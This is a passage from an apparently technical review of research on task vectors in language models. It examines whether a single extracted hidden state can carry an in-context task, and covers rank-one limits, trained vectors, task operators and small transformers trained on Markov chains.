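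Pairs of tasks with the same inputs and the same possible answers provide a better test, since a vector that carried only the answer set would work equally well for both. Some of the original experiments used such pairs. In Hendel and colleagues' conflicting-task test, the model usually followed the "first item" vector even when the demonstrations showed "last item". Both tasks have the same candidates, so the vector must have carried information about which one to choose. Next letter and previous letter are another such pair, and the next-letter vector worked very well. The answer-set explanation is therefore a serious possibility for classification and capitals, but it can't account for every task vector.

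Even a vector that passes this test may hold only part of the task. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) points out that finding task information in a hidden state doesn't show which components of a concept the model has recovered, whether it has also picked up irrelevant features, or whether the demonstrations fit only one concept. For example, the tasks "first item" and "last item" differ only in position, so the vector could specify just the position while the model uses procedures already in its weights for everything else.

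## Testing mappings that a single vector may be unable to carry

Most of the tasks so far run in one direction, like turning "a" into "A". In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the rule is to swap the case, so the model has to check the case of each query to know which way to convert it. Dong and colleagues call tasks like this bijection tasks, which combine a one-to-one mapping with its inverse. Every query still has exactly one right answer. From a simplified model of attention, they predicted that patching in a single vector would fail on these tasks even where the demonstrations themselves worked.

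The prediction follows from a conjecture about what a task vector is. In 2025, Dong and colleagues proposed the Linear Combination Conjecture, that the vector acts like a single demonstration, which the model forms as a weighted sum of the original ones. In the version they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, they renamed it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and described the vector more loosely, as encoding one demonstration distilled from the originals.

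A model could use such a composite demonstration, like a real one, either to recognise a stored task or to fit a new mapping. So the conjecture by itself isn't evidence for either reading, but it does imply a limit on what the vector can carry.

### From many demonstrations to one

The simplified model is a transformer with linear attention, which weights earlier tokens by dot products without the usual normalisation. In its regression task, each prompt has its own random matrix $W$, each demonstration is a pair of vectors $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = W x_i$, and the model has to output $W x_{\text{test}}$. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the matrices whose columns are the inputs and outputs of the $n$ demonstrations.

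Suppose first that each token holds a whole pair. One attention layer can then add up the outputs, weighting each one by how well its input matches the query:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n}\, Y X^\top x_{\text{test}}$$

The model behaves as if its estimate of $W$ were a multiple of $YX^\top$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from $W = 0$, gives the same estimate.

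Each demonstration now consists of three tokens, $x_i$, an arrow and $y_i$, and the arrow starts as a vector of zeros. Dong and colleagues show that the training loss has stationary points at which the first layer joins each $x_i$ to its $y_i$ and writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at the arrow. With weights $\beta$, and ignoring constant factors, the hidden state at the arrow is the pair $(X\beta,\, Y\beta)$. Because the task is linear, $Y\beta = W X\beta$, so this pair is itself a correct demonstration of the task. Small models trained from scratch learned parameters with much the same structure.

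Finally, patch that hidden state into a zero-shot prompt. The only pair available is now $(X\beta,\, Y\beta)$, so the same attention formula gives

$$W' = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one. It maps a query $x$ to $Y\beta$ multiplied by the number $(X\beta)\cdot x$, so every output lies on the same line. With ten demonstrations in the prompt, $YX^\top$ can have rank up to ten.

A small example shows what gets lost. Let "a" be $(1, 0)$ and "A" be $(0, 1)$, with the demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a". Then

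$$YX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the two letters correctly. If the vector weights both demonstrations equally, $X\beta$ and $Y\beta$ are both $(1, 1)$, and $W'$ sends "a" and "A" alike to $(1, 1)$, halfway between the two. If the vector uses only "a → A", then $W'$ handles "a" correctly but sends "A" to zero.

### Why a rank-one matrix cannot swap two vectors

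Dong and colleagues prove that, for non-zero vectors $x$ and $y$, a rank-one matrix $W$ can satisfy both $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

The proof is short. Any rank-one matrix has the form $W = ab^\top$, so $y = a\,(b \cdot x)$ and $x = a\,(b \cdot y)$. Both vectors are multiples of $a$, which means that $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then

$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2 x$$

so $c$ is 1 or −1. In the other direction, $xx^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ maps $x$ to itself, and its negative maps $x$ to $-x$.

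If task vectors in real language models have the same limit, they should fail on all two-way tasks except copying, where $y = x$, and tasks in which the model represents each output as the negative of its input. Dong and colleagues suggest that antonyms are a task of this second kind.

### The results in Llama

They tested this in Llama-7B with ten demonstrations per prompt. For each pair of tasks they measured accuracy in each direction separately and then with both directions mixed:

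| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, reverse | Both ways, in context | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present and past perfect | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
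| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present and past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Copying | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Letter case is the clearest example. The model swaps case perfectly when the demonstrations are in the prompt, and the vector works well for either direction alone, but the vector scores only 0.55 when the directions are mixed. According to Dong and colleagues, the vector can lead the model to the correct letter, but the model then fails to distinguish uppercase from lowercase. They reported results from the best layer for each task, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the failure.

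The bottom rows of the eight mixed tasks are much less informative, because in-context learning does poorly there too. If half the queries come from each side, a model that always does the task in one direction will score about half its one-way accuracy. For present and past tense, that would be about 0.49 in context, and the model scored only 0.52 with ten demonstrations. It had hardly learned the two-way rule, so there was little for a vector to capture. French and the past perfect are only somewhat better, at 0.54 and 0.55. The results for letter case, the "-ing" form, plurals and Italian deserve the most weight.

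By the same arithmetic, a letter-case vector that always mapped in one direction would score about 0.46 or 0.50, depending on the direction, and a Spanish vector would score about 0.38 or 0.44. The actual scores, 0.55 and 0.43, are roughly what we would expect if each vector induced one of the two tasks, or a mixture of them, rather than random answers.

Dong and colleagues also looked for signs of the linear model's mechanism in real language models. They used saliency maps, which estimate how much each attention weight matters by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss. At layer 10, the output tokens drew mainly on their own demonstrations, as if joining $x_i$ to $y_i$. At layer 12, the last arrow drew on all the outputs, and patching worked best at the next layer, 13. When they changed one demonstration at a time, later demonstrations affected the vector more than earlier ones, which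 matched the weights they had derived for a model whose arrows can attend only to earlier tokens.

This is decent evidence that the arrow collects information from all the demonstrations, but weaker evidence that this information is a blended demonstration. Dong and colleagues point out that a blend would explain why some vectors decode to possible answers, since $Y\beta$ is a mixture of outputs. That fits the cities in GPT-J's capitals vector, but not the previous-letter vector in LLaMA 13B, which decoded to "alphabet" and "preceding", neither of which is an output of the task.

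### Does the rank-one limit explain the failures?

The conjecture successfully predicted a failure that nobody had reported. But the linear model, taken literally, rules out too much. A language model answers with the highest-scoring token, so if all its outputs lay on one line, it could give at most two answers, one when $(X\beta)\cdot x$ is positive and one when it is negative. It could not capitalize a whole alphabet, yet Llama-7B's vector did so with an accuracy of 0.91. Even on the two-way task, the vector could lead to the right letter.

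The real model must therefore be getting a good deal from elsewhere, presumably from what its weights contain about letters. Dong and colleagues did not face this problem when they reproduced task vectors in linear transformers, because they tested only tasks whose matrix $W$ was itself rank one. On those tasks, the vector did about as well as one ordinary demonstration.

The theorem also depends on how the linear model produces its answer. It keeps inputs and outputs in separate halves of the hidden state and reads the answer from the output half alone. A model that can start from a copy of the query and then correct it has an easier job. Suppose that a lowercase letter is $l + c$ and its capital is $l - c$, where $l$ represents the letter, $c$ represents the case, and the two are orthogonal. Then

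$$\left(I - \frac{2\,cc^\top}{\lVert c \rVert^2}\right)(l \pm c) = l \mp c$$

The correction, $2cc^\top/\lVert c \rVert^2$, has rank one, yet it swaps all 26 pairs. Transformers carry their hidden states forward by addition, so they can naturally copy a state and correct it. Whether Llama represents letters this way is an open question, but a single rank-one operation could in principle swap case. Dong and colleagues found the failure in vectors extracted from Llama, and the theorem does not make it inevitable.

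The stored-task reading gives a different explanation. Text contains many examples of capitalising, lower-casing and translating into Italian, but few of "translate into whichever language this word isn't in". If the vector is an index to one stored procedure, the model will apply only one of the two directions and get about half the queries right. When the demonstrations are in the context, the model could do better by combining two procedures, perhaps attending to the demonstrations whose inputs look like the query.

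A more mundane possibility is that the dummy query causes the problem. If the extraction prompt ends in "k →", the hidden state in the middle layers may already be specific to that query, encoding "make it a capital" instead of "swap the case". The vector would then work for lowercase queries and fail for uppercase ones. Measuring accuracy separately for real queries that match the dummy query's case and those that don't would test this. An overall score of 0.55 can't, because a vector that was equally unreliable for both cases would give the same score.

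#### Copying and antonyms

The two exceptions are not conclusive either. Dong and colleagues explain the antonym result by the case $y = -x$, in which "happy" and "sad" are opposite vectors. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that adding a fixed vector can't lead from a word to its antonym and back, but this doesn't rule out their explanation, because reversing a vector is a different operation. Still, high accuracy alone doesn't show that the model represents antonyms as opposite vectors in the space where it applies the map, as the explanation requires.

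A stored symmetric relation explains the exceptions just as well. "Opposite" is a familiar relation, and the instruction to give the opposite is the same for "happy" as for "sad", so the model doesn't have to determine which side of the pair the query is on. The same is true of copying. The English–Italian task, however, requires a choice between two procedures. Separating the two explanations would require either a symmetric relation that is common in training but whose pairs are not opposite vectors, or a two-way task that appeared often in training.

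Where the model succeeds with demonstrations but fails with the vector, the demonstrations supplied something that the vector lacked. For letter case, a task the model can do perfectly, the gap is 45 percentage points. So the equation $T([S,x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$ fails for some tasks the model can learn in context, at least if $\mathcal{A}(S)$ is the hidden state that the standard procedure extracts. The missing information could be in other token positions, or the model could be recomputing it for each query.

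### One demonstration or several vectors

If a task vector acts like a single demonstration, it should be about as useful as one. In Llama-13B, Dong and colleagues measured both, again building the vector from ten demonstrations:

| Tasks | One demonstration, no vector | Vector, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Letters and lists | 73.7% | 86.2% |
| Translation | 57.8% | 73.5% |
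| Grammar | 56.2% | 85.2% |
| Two-way | 44.8% | 50.7% |

The vector did as well as one real demonstration on factual knowledge and better everywhere else. This fits the newer name, since a representative demonstration should be better than one picked at random. It also suggests that the vector carries evidence from several demonstrations about which task to do. A single example of "go → going" leaves more doubt about the task than ten examples do, and a vector only as informative as a typical demonstration should leave as much doubt as a single example.

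The conjecture also implies that using several vectors may help where one fails. In the linear model, $k$ different vectors act as $k$ demonstrations and can together produce a map of rank up to $k$. Dong and colleagues took prompts that already contained a few demonstrations and replaced the hidden state at every arrow, using a different vector for each. They compared this with replacing only the last arrow's hidden state.

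The gains were small. With four demonstrations in the prompt, Llama-13B scored 67.2% on two-way tasks without a patch, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with five. Averaged over all tasks, the extra vectors raised its accuracy from 84.7% to 85.6%. In Pythia-12B, the average rose from 79.6% to 79.9%, which is less than the variation between repeated trials. Accuracy fell slightly in a few categories.

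If rank were the main obstacle, four additional vectors would probably have added more than two points. Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to how real models process text. In their linear model, every arrow can attend to the whole prompt, whereas in Llama only the last one can, so Llama relies on it most. This is plausible and agrees with Hendel and colleagues' finding that a vector at the last arrow can override conflicting demonstrations. But it also makes this experiment a weak test of the rank-one explanation, since the added vectors may have helped so little because Llama largely ignores their positions.

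### Vectors trained by gradient descent

All the failures in this section involve extracted vectors. A different kind of vector might still succeed, and there is good evidence that extraction often misses vectors that work. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, the vectors that Yang and colleagues trained by gradient descent reached 83.5% in zero-shot prompts, compared with 37.8% for extracted hidden states and 37.3% for function vectors.

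Training computes a loss from the correct answers and backpropagates it through the later layers, adjusting the vector to make those answers more probable. It also uses much more data. For antonyms, Yang and colleagues fitted the vector on 240 pairs and used another 160 to decide when to stop, whereas the extracted vectors came from prompts with eight demonstrations. Success therefore shows what a vector can make the frozen model do, but doesn't show that the model produces such a vector when it processes demonstrations.

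The difference is clearest in a test where Yang and colleagues added the vector at the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last. Trained vectors still reached 78.4%, while vectors extracted from that position scored between 2 and 3%. The fourth token comes too early to contain information about the task from the demonstrations, so there is nothing useful to extract, but the later layers still respond to a suitable vector added there. The 78.4% result therefore doesn't show that the model normally represents the task at that position.

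Trained vectors also have some effect when added in the later layers, where extracted vectors stop working. The failure of extracted vectors there had looked like evidence that the model cannot use a task vector beyond a certain point. Late trained vectors decode into words related to the task, while early ones decode into words that look random. Yang and colleagues conclude that late vectors directly raise the scores of the answer words, and that early ones do so only after the layers in between have transformed them. Training will produce vectors that act directly where this is possible, whether or not in-context learning ever works that way.

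Much of what training puts into a vector may be the set of possible answers. Yang and colleagues took a vector trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and applied it to six other tasks. With the vector, the model scored 46.2% on RTE, which has the same labels, and at most 1.3% on the rest. RTE has only two labels, so 46.2% is no better than guessing. The vector evidently made the model answer "true" or "false" without helping it choose between them.

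Yang and colleagues are more confident that the effects of trained vectors resemble those of ordinary in-context learning. They followed the hidden states through the layers and found that trained vectors moved them along similar paths, which they take as a sign that the vectors capture the essence of in-context learning. However, they measured the accuracy of the answer decoded at each layer, the gap between the right and wrong labels, and the alignment with the labels' output vectors. Any intervention that leads to correct answers should eventually improve all three, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

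Training can even give a vector content that the model could not have supplied. Kuratov and colleagues found that one trained input vector could make a frozen model reproduce nearly 800 random tokens. Random text has no pattern for the model to recognise, so the vector must have acquired the sequence from its training target. Likewise, if a trained vector made the model perform an unfamiliar task, that would not be evidence that the model had inferred the task from examples.

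The gap between trained and extracted vectors also appears in styles of answering. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared a trained shift of the hidden states with extracted directions on nine behaviours in 18 models. The trained shift scored 0.68 on average, while the best of six extracted variants scored 0.17, even with its strength tuned on held-out instructions. For writing in bullet points, the two scored almost the same, 0.89 and 0.88. For writing in French or like a pirate, the extracted directions did no better than the unmodified model. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that no vector would work.

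Training a vector to swap letter case, a two-way task, would test whether the extracted vector fails because no single vector can make Llama do the task or because the demonstrations don't produce a suitable vector at the last arrow. If the trained vector swapped case reliably, the rank-one limit could not explain the failure, and the problem would lie in the extracted vector. If the trained vector also failed, that would strengthen the case for a limit on single vectors, though the optimiser might have missed one that works. Yang and colleagues trained vectors for antonyms, the two-way task that extracted vectors already do fairly well, but not for any task that combines a mapping with a different inverse.

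## Finding task information that is spread over positions or depends on the query

A model may still have a reusable representation of a task it can do with demonstrations, even if a vector from the last arrow fails to induce that task. The standard procedure takes a vector from a single position and inserts the same vector for every query, so it can miss task information that is at other positions, in several pieces, or in an operation whose effect changes with the query. The rank-one limit that Dong and colleagues derived applies to one inserted vector, so it doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

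A task vector's accuracy can also depend on the layout of the prompt. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extracted task vectors for English-to-French translation, trying every layer. In Qwen3-8B, the vector gave 49% accuracy when the prompts used the field names "Input:" and "Output:", but under 5% when they used an arrow. With eight demonstrations in context, the model scored 69% and 66%, so it had identified the task in both layouts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector did better with the arrow (64%) than with the field names (53%). A vector's failure in one layout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a representation of the task.

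### Categories defined only by the examples

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked at tasks whose rule can only be inferred from several demonstrations, such as sorting items into categories. In the invented prompt "sparrow → X, trout → Y, eagle → X, salmon → Y, robin →", the answer should be X. But "sparrow → X" alone leaves open whether X means birds, small animals or animals in general, and only the contrast with the fish shows that it means birds. A demonstration like "France → Paris", however, is nearly enough by itself to identify the task.

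According to Zheng and colleagues, information from each demonstration first moves to the position of its answer, where it forms a "local task vector". In some tasks, the local vectors converge in later layers into a global vector, the kind that Hendel and colleagues patched. In categorisation tasks they do not converge, so no global vector forms.

To check whether a task's information is spread over positions, one can patch the last arrow and the answer positions separately, in a prompt with the same layout but uninformative demonstrations. If overwriting the last arrow fails at every layer but overwriting all the answer positions together works, the task information was in the original prompt's hidden states but was never gathered at the arrow. The answer positions must be patched early enough for later attention heads to read from them, so the two patches will generally work at different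 layers. If both fail, the information may still be somewhere else, for example at the input words.

Categorisation is especially relevant to the new-mapping reading because X and Y have no established connection to birds and fish, so the model has to get the pairing from the prompt. If the last arrow held the parameters of an inferred function, we would most expect to find them in this task. The lack of a global vector therefore counts against one vector holding the new mapping, but not against the model having learned it, since the local vectors could hold it between them. As with the fruit code earlier, the model also uses stored knowledge, in this case of what a bird is.

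It makes sense that the local vectors stay separate here, because the vectors at X and Y have to differ. Averaging them would keep what they share, perhaps "sort animals into X and Y", but lose which label is for birds and which is for fish. In principle, one vector could encode the whole rule, as a direction separating birds from fish with a label at each end, so the result shows what the models do, not a limit on what a vector can hold.

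The model might also have no summary of the rule, and instead compare "robin" with each animal and copy the label of the most similar one. Zheng and colleagues argue that the local vectors encode a high-level abstraction of the rule, which would be more than a record of one animal and its label. But these possibilities are hard to tell apart when each local vector belongs to a particular demonstration.

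### Decodable at most tokens, transferable at few

Li and colleagues used prompts with "Q:" before each query and "A:" before each answer. The task vector usually came from the colon after the last "A", but they also searched for task vectors at other tokens that appear in every prompt: "Q", the colon after it, the line break before "A", and "A" itself. They saved the hidden states at each of these tokens, patched them into the same token of a zero-shot prompt, and repeated the search for the best layer for each token.

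Accuracy was close to zero on most tasks. The few exceptions included choosing the first item of a list, which Li and colleagues attribute to answers that begin with the same token as the input.

They then trained linear classifiers to identify the task from the same hidden states. Once the prompt contained one complete demonstration, the classifiers distinguished 14 tasks almost perfectly at nearly every one of these tokens. Vocabulary could explain some of this accuracy, since only the capitals task is full of country names. But accuracy was still high on nine list tasks that used the same words, although those tasks also differ in list and answer length.

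So a token can contain enough information to identify the task without being able to induce it. This is another gap between probing and patching, and a very wide one. Li and colleagues call the transferable representation "just-in-time" because it appears at the token right before the model answers.

This experiment patched only one token at a time, so it would miss a representation formed by several tokens together. If "Q" and "A" each held part of the task, for example, patching either one alone would not work. The experiment is good evidence that the colon before the answer is special among single positions, but weaker evidence that the other positions contribute nothing.

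### A vector for each part of the answer

The vector at that colon also covers only part of the task when the answer has several parts. Li and colleagues gave models chains such as "upper, Greece, artists", where the right answer is "lower, Athens, artistes". The patched vector induced the antonym but not the capital or the translation. When the task was to give the first, middle and last words of a five-word list, it supported only the first word. They measured how the effect faded from word to word using only queries that the model had answered completely correctly with eight demonstrations, so the failures don't come from tasks that were too hard for it.

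The effect faded more slowly on some tasks. A single vector supported longer answers to some extent when the model had to repeat a simple task three times, or reverse or shift a whole list. Li and colleagues suggest that models divide a task into independent parts where they can, and represent each part only when they reach it.

The task of turning car descriptions into JSON, mentioned earlier, shows this in more detail. Tikhonov and colleagues use the name "sub-task vectors" for the hidden states they patched in from matching positions in the last demonstration's answer. Over 100 descriptions, the average probability of the correct next token in Llama-3-8B was:

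| Next token | No patch | Vector at the arrow | Sub-task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The rows for field names are less informative because the names are the same in every example. A hidden state taken just before "color" may already contain that word, so the patch may only copy it. The values differ between cars, and a state saved before "green" in the demonstration made the model write "red" for a red car. That state must have carried something like "give the colour here" rather than the answer itself.

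A single vector for the whole task fails here, but the result still supports task vectors in a way, because each sub-task vector comes from a different car and works on the new one. The demonstrations seem to produce several reusable vectors, and the usual procedure extracts only the one at the arrow, which has almost no effect in this case.

### What demonstrations do to an attention head

All the vectors discussed so far are fixed once extracted. Xiong and colleagues started from the attention mechanism and derived the form of the demonstrations' effect in a single head.

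At a given position, let $s_i$ be the head's attention score for token $i$, and $v_i$ the vector it reads from that token. The head's output is a weighted average:

$$u = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{s_i}$$

Now separate the demonstration tokens, $C$, from the rest of the prompt. Let $Z'$ be the part of $Z$ that comes from the tokens outside $C$. If the head ignored the demonstrations, its output would be

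$$u' = \frac{1}{Z'}\sum_{i \notin C} e^{s_i} v_i$$

The sum over these tokens therefore equals $Z'u'$, and the full output is

$$u = \frac{Z'}{Z}\,u' + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i \in C} e^{s_i} v_i = w\,u' + b$$

Here $w$ is the share of attention that stays on the query and the other tokens outside the demonstrations, and $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations. The demonstrations thus do two things. They add $b$, and they turn down the head's existing output, because attention has to add up to 1. Subtracting $u'$ from both sides gives the change they cause:

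$$u - u' = b - (1-w)\,u'$$

A fixed added vector can supply $b$ but not the other term, which depends on $u'$ and so on the query. Suppose $w = 0.25$ and $b = (0, 3)$. For a query with $u' = (4, 0)$, the demonstrations change the output to $(1, 3)$, which means adding $(-3, 3)$. For a query with $u' = (-4, 0)$, they change it to $(-1, 3)$, which means adding $(3, 3)$. The best fixed vector for both queries is $(0, 3)$, which leaves the query's part of the output four times too large.

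The equation holds for any text placed before a query, even irrelevant text, so it doesn't by itself show how models learn from examples. The empirical question is whether $w$ and $b$ stay the same from one query to the next. Xiong and colleagues measured both for four models and three tasks, using 32 queries each. On average, the standard deviation of $w$ was less than 10% of its mean at 81% of the combinations of head, layer and token. The vectors $b$ for different queries had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 at 92% of the combinations.

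This is evidence against a nearest-neighbour mechanism in these tasks, since a head that looked up the most similar demonstration would read something different for each query. However, the few heads that matter most could be among the unstable ones. When Xiong and colleagues averaged over 32 queries instead of 8 on one task, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 28.1%, but the stability figures hardly changed. They suggest that the extra queries improved the estimates at a few critical sites, which would barely show in an average over all sites.

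### Replaying the operation without demonstrations

A task operator is the collection of these $w$ and $b$ values. Xiong and colleagues average them over queries for every head in every layer, separately for each fixed token of the prompt template. They use one shared set of values for the tokens in the query's content and another for the tokens the model generates. Then they run the model without demonstrations, multiply each head's output by its $w$ and add its $b$. Although the values are the same for every query, their effect depends on the query because $w$ multiplies the head's output.

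This only approximates in-context learning. In the exact equation, $u'$ comes from a run in which earlier layers have processed the demonstrations, whereas the replay uses the head's output in a run without demonstrations.

The results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, were:

| Task | Zero-shot | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | In context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
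| Singular to plural | 0.0 | 64.8 | 53.9 | 75.0 | 82.8 |
| Capitalise a letter sequence | 0.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a letter sequence | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Remove repeated letters | 0.0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 19.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 21.2 | 22.7 | 19.7 | 33.3 | 34.9 |

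The most striking case is reversal, which the model can do with demonstrations. Neither kind of vector captures much of this ability, but the operator captures most of it. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, scoring 6% with either vector, 52% with the operator and 48% with demonstrations.

The results for removing repeated letters are less clear-cut. In Qwen3-8B, the function vector averaged 56% over ten sets of demonstrations, compared with 64% for the operator. In Llama 3.1 8B, the function vector scored 2% and the operator 28%. Whether a fixed vector is enough can evidently depend on the model as much as on the task.

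I would put less weight on the reasoning results.

The scoring cut outputs off after 512 tokens and took whatever followed the words "The answer is", so a model that solved a problem but ended differently would probably get no credit. Demonstrations that all end in "The answer is" would then raise the score without improving the reasoning. An operator extracted from GSM8K raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 to 51.2%, the same score as with an operator from MATH-500 itself. Much of what these demonstrations contribute therefore seems to be a general way of answering.

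#### Position or scaling

The operator differs from a task vector both in having a scaling term and in acting at many more positions. Xiong and colleagues separated these in Qwen3-4B by applying the operator only at some positions:

| Where the operator acts | Capitalise | Reverse | Remove repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template tokens only | 100.0% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Template and query content | 100.0% | 18.0% | 2.3% |
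| Template and generated tokens | 100.0% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| All of these | 100.0% | 39.1% | 17.2% |

For reversal, most of the improvement comes from intervening at more positions. This is probably because demonstrations in the prompt provide task information before the model processes the query's letters, so it can prepare them for reversal as it processes them. A patch at the final colon adds that information too late, after the model has already processed the letters.

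The operator has no separate values for the first, second or third letter. When Xiong and colleagues gave it separate values, reversal got worse by 2 to 10 points. So the operator sends the letters a general signal, and the model's own weights do the reversing, which fits the stored-task reading.

The evidence that scaling is necessary is weaker. With only $w$ or only $b$ at the template tokens, accuracy fell to zero on all five word and letter tasks. But an ordinary task vector, which has no scaling term, reached 92% on capitalisation in the same model. The ablation shows that this operator's $w$ and $b$ don't work separately, perhaps because errors build up when every layer gets an incomplete correction. It doesn't rule out inducing these tasks with a fixed vector.

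### Fitting a correction to the query

In May 2026, Kwon and colleagues took a more direct route and fitted a correction that depends on the query. They ran the model on 256 unlabelled queries, with and without demonstrations, and recorded the final hidden states $h_{\text{icl}}$ and $h_{\text{zs}}$. They then used ridge regression to find the matrix $W$ that best predicts the difference:

$$h_{\text{icl}} - h_{\text{zs}} \approx W h_{\text{zs}}$$

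Kwon and colleagues add $Wh_{\text{zs}}$ to the final hidden state for a new query. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight classification datasets from 63.5% zero-shot to 75.2%, compared with 82.7% in context. Replacing $W$ with a small neural network gave 77.7%, while a constant vector gave 55.7%, which is worse than no correction. They conclude that the correction has to depend on the query.

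That is true at the final layer, where a constant shifts each label's logit by the same amount for every query. It may not be true halfway through the model, because later layers can still combine a vector with the query. Ordinary task vectors, inserted at the best layer for each task, scored 70.8% on the same datasets, and 72.3% when they were given the same 256 labeled queries. Compared with these task vectors, the fitted correction has an advantage of about 3 points rather than 19.

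*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* gives a related example from questions about images.

 

That 2026 paper uses two learned vectors, a "context" vector and a "readout" vector. When the correct answer to a yes/no question was "no", the model answered "yes" 45% of the time with the readout vector alone, but only 26% with both. When "yes" was correct, it gave that answer about 80% of the time in both cases. The context vector therefore made the answer depend more on the image rather than just favouring "no", which a constant added after the last layer cannot do.

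The regression tests by Kwon and colleagues are more direct evidence about new mappings. Each prompt had 30 demonstrations in which the output was a weighted sum of six numbers. The weights were drawn at random, so they can't have been stored in the model. The inputs and weights have variance 1, so a model that always answered zero would have an expected squared error of 6. Llama-3.1-8B had an error of 3.97 in context, 5.13 with the fitted correction, 5.23 with a function vector and 5.97 with a task vector.

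The model learned a little about the weights from the demonstrations, although six exact examples are normally enough to determine them. The task vector carried almost none of this information. This may be partly because a number takes several tokens to write, while the patch acts only once. The fitted correction acted at every token but still recovered less than half of the improvement.

Longer answers also need different corrections at different positions. On GSM8K, a matrix fitted at the first generated token and applied at every token cut accuracy from 22.3% to 1.6%. A matrix fitted on all positions raised accuracy from 22.3% to 28.6%, far below the 49.7% reached with in-context demonstrations.

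Even when $W$ fits well, the model may not compute anything like it when reading demonstrations. The regression is fitted to the model's responses to 256 queries, which provide much more information than the demonstrations contain. It can even use what another model inferred. When Kwon and colleagues adapted the method to transfer corrections from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 7-billion-parameter one, the smaller model's average rose from 73.6% to 80.0%.

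### How much of the one-vector claim survives

The original claim was that the demonstrations' contribution is independent of the query and fits in one vector. The task operator supports the first part of this claim, but it uses more than one vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a task vector has 4,096 numbers, while an operator has 132,096 for each position type it covers (4,096 for $b$ and 32 for $w$ in each of 32 layers). All of these numbers stay fixed across queries.

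A single vector still describes familiar tasks well when the answer is short and one or two demonstrations nearly identify the task, as with plurals, capital cities and capitalisation. For the car descriptions, a single vector describes each field but not the whole output. It is a poor description of reversal, at least in the models tested, and of the counting tasks that Li and colleagues could not transfer.

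Categorisation and regression with random weights are harder tests of independence, because the model may have to consult the demonstrations again for each query. The equation for a single head suggests a way to check this in the animal example, where one could measure $b$ at the last arrow for several birds and several fish. If the heads that matter read the same thing from the demonstrations in both cases, the model has a fixed summary of the rule, even if it is spread over many positions. If they read mostly from X for birds and from Y for fish, the model is looking up the answer in the demonstrations, and no fixed set of values for $w$ and $b$ will reproduce what it does. Xiong and colleagues measured this stability only on tasks the model could have known from training (translation, reversal and arithmetic).

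## Training small transformers so that the stored tasks are known

It is hard to tell which tasks are unfamiliar to a large language model. Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch avoid this problem because they choose the training tasks and can hold others back. When the tasks are simple enough, they can also calculate what the model should predict if it retrieves a stored task and what it should predict if it infers a new one.

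Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from $K$ randomly drawn Markov chains, each with ten states. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain counts as a task. The earlier states in a sequence serve as the demonstrations, the current state is the query, and the chain's table of transition probabilities is the mapping. The input has no label identifying the chain that produced the sequence.

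### Two stored chains and a new one

Suppose there are two states, "a" and "b", and two training chains. The sticky chain stays in its current state 90% of the time, and the alternating chain switches 90% of the time. A model trained on both chains has to predict the state that follows "a a a b b b b a a".

Gibson and colleagues compare their transformers with four ideal predictors. Two are memorizing predictors, which assume that one of the training chains produced the sequence. The other two are generalizing predictors, which assume only that the chain came from the same random distribution as the training chains. One predictor of each kind uses the frequencies of single states, and the other uses the frequencies of neighbouring pairs.

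Let $T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$ be the probability that chain $k$ moves from state $\mu$ to state $\tau$, and let $S$ be the sequence so far. The pair memorizer averages the stored probabilities, weighting each chain by how likely it is to have produced $S$:

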